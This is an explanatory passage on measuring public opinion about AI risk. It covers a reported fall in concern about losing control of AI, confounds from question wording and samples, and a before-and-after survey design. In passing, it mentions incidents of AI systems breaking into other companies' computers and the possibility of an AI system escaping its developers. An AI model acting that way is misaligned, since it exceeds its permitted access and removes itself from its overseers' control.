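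Concern about losing control of AI reportedly fell from 67% to 36% in surveys by the Seismic Foundation, but this result calls for the same caution. It is unconfirmed, and it should not count as evidence of a change in opinion unless the two surveys used the same question and comparable samples. Sampling error could not produce a 31-point fall in surveys of ordinary size, but a change of question easily could, as the AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban showed. A change in the countries surveyed could also matter, since the survey announced in the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* covers more than 10,000 people across the United States and Europe.

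Even a perfect series of identical polls could not show how much extinction warnings changed opinion, because people hear them alongside other news about AI. In the autumn of 2026, Ortutay and Sanders note, AI leaders were calling for a slowdown while data centres became an issue in major election races. Americans had also heard about real incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. To isolate the effect of the warnings, researchers would need a comparable population that experienced the same events but heard nothing about extinction.

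The nearest practical substitute is a survey that is already under way when a prominent warning appears unexpectedly. Researchers could compare people interviewed in the two days before the warning with those interviewed in the two days after, since little else should have changed. This would capture only the immediate reaction, and people who answer a survey quickly may differ from those who need several reminders. The comparison would also fail if the warning came with other news, such as a resignation or an AI system escaping from its developers.
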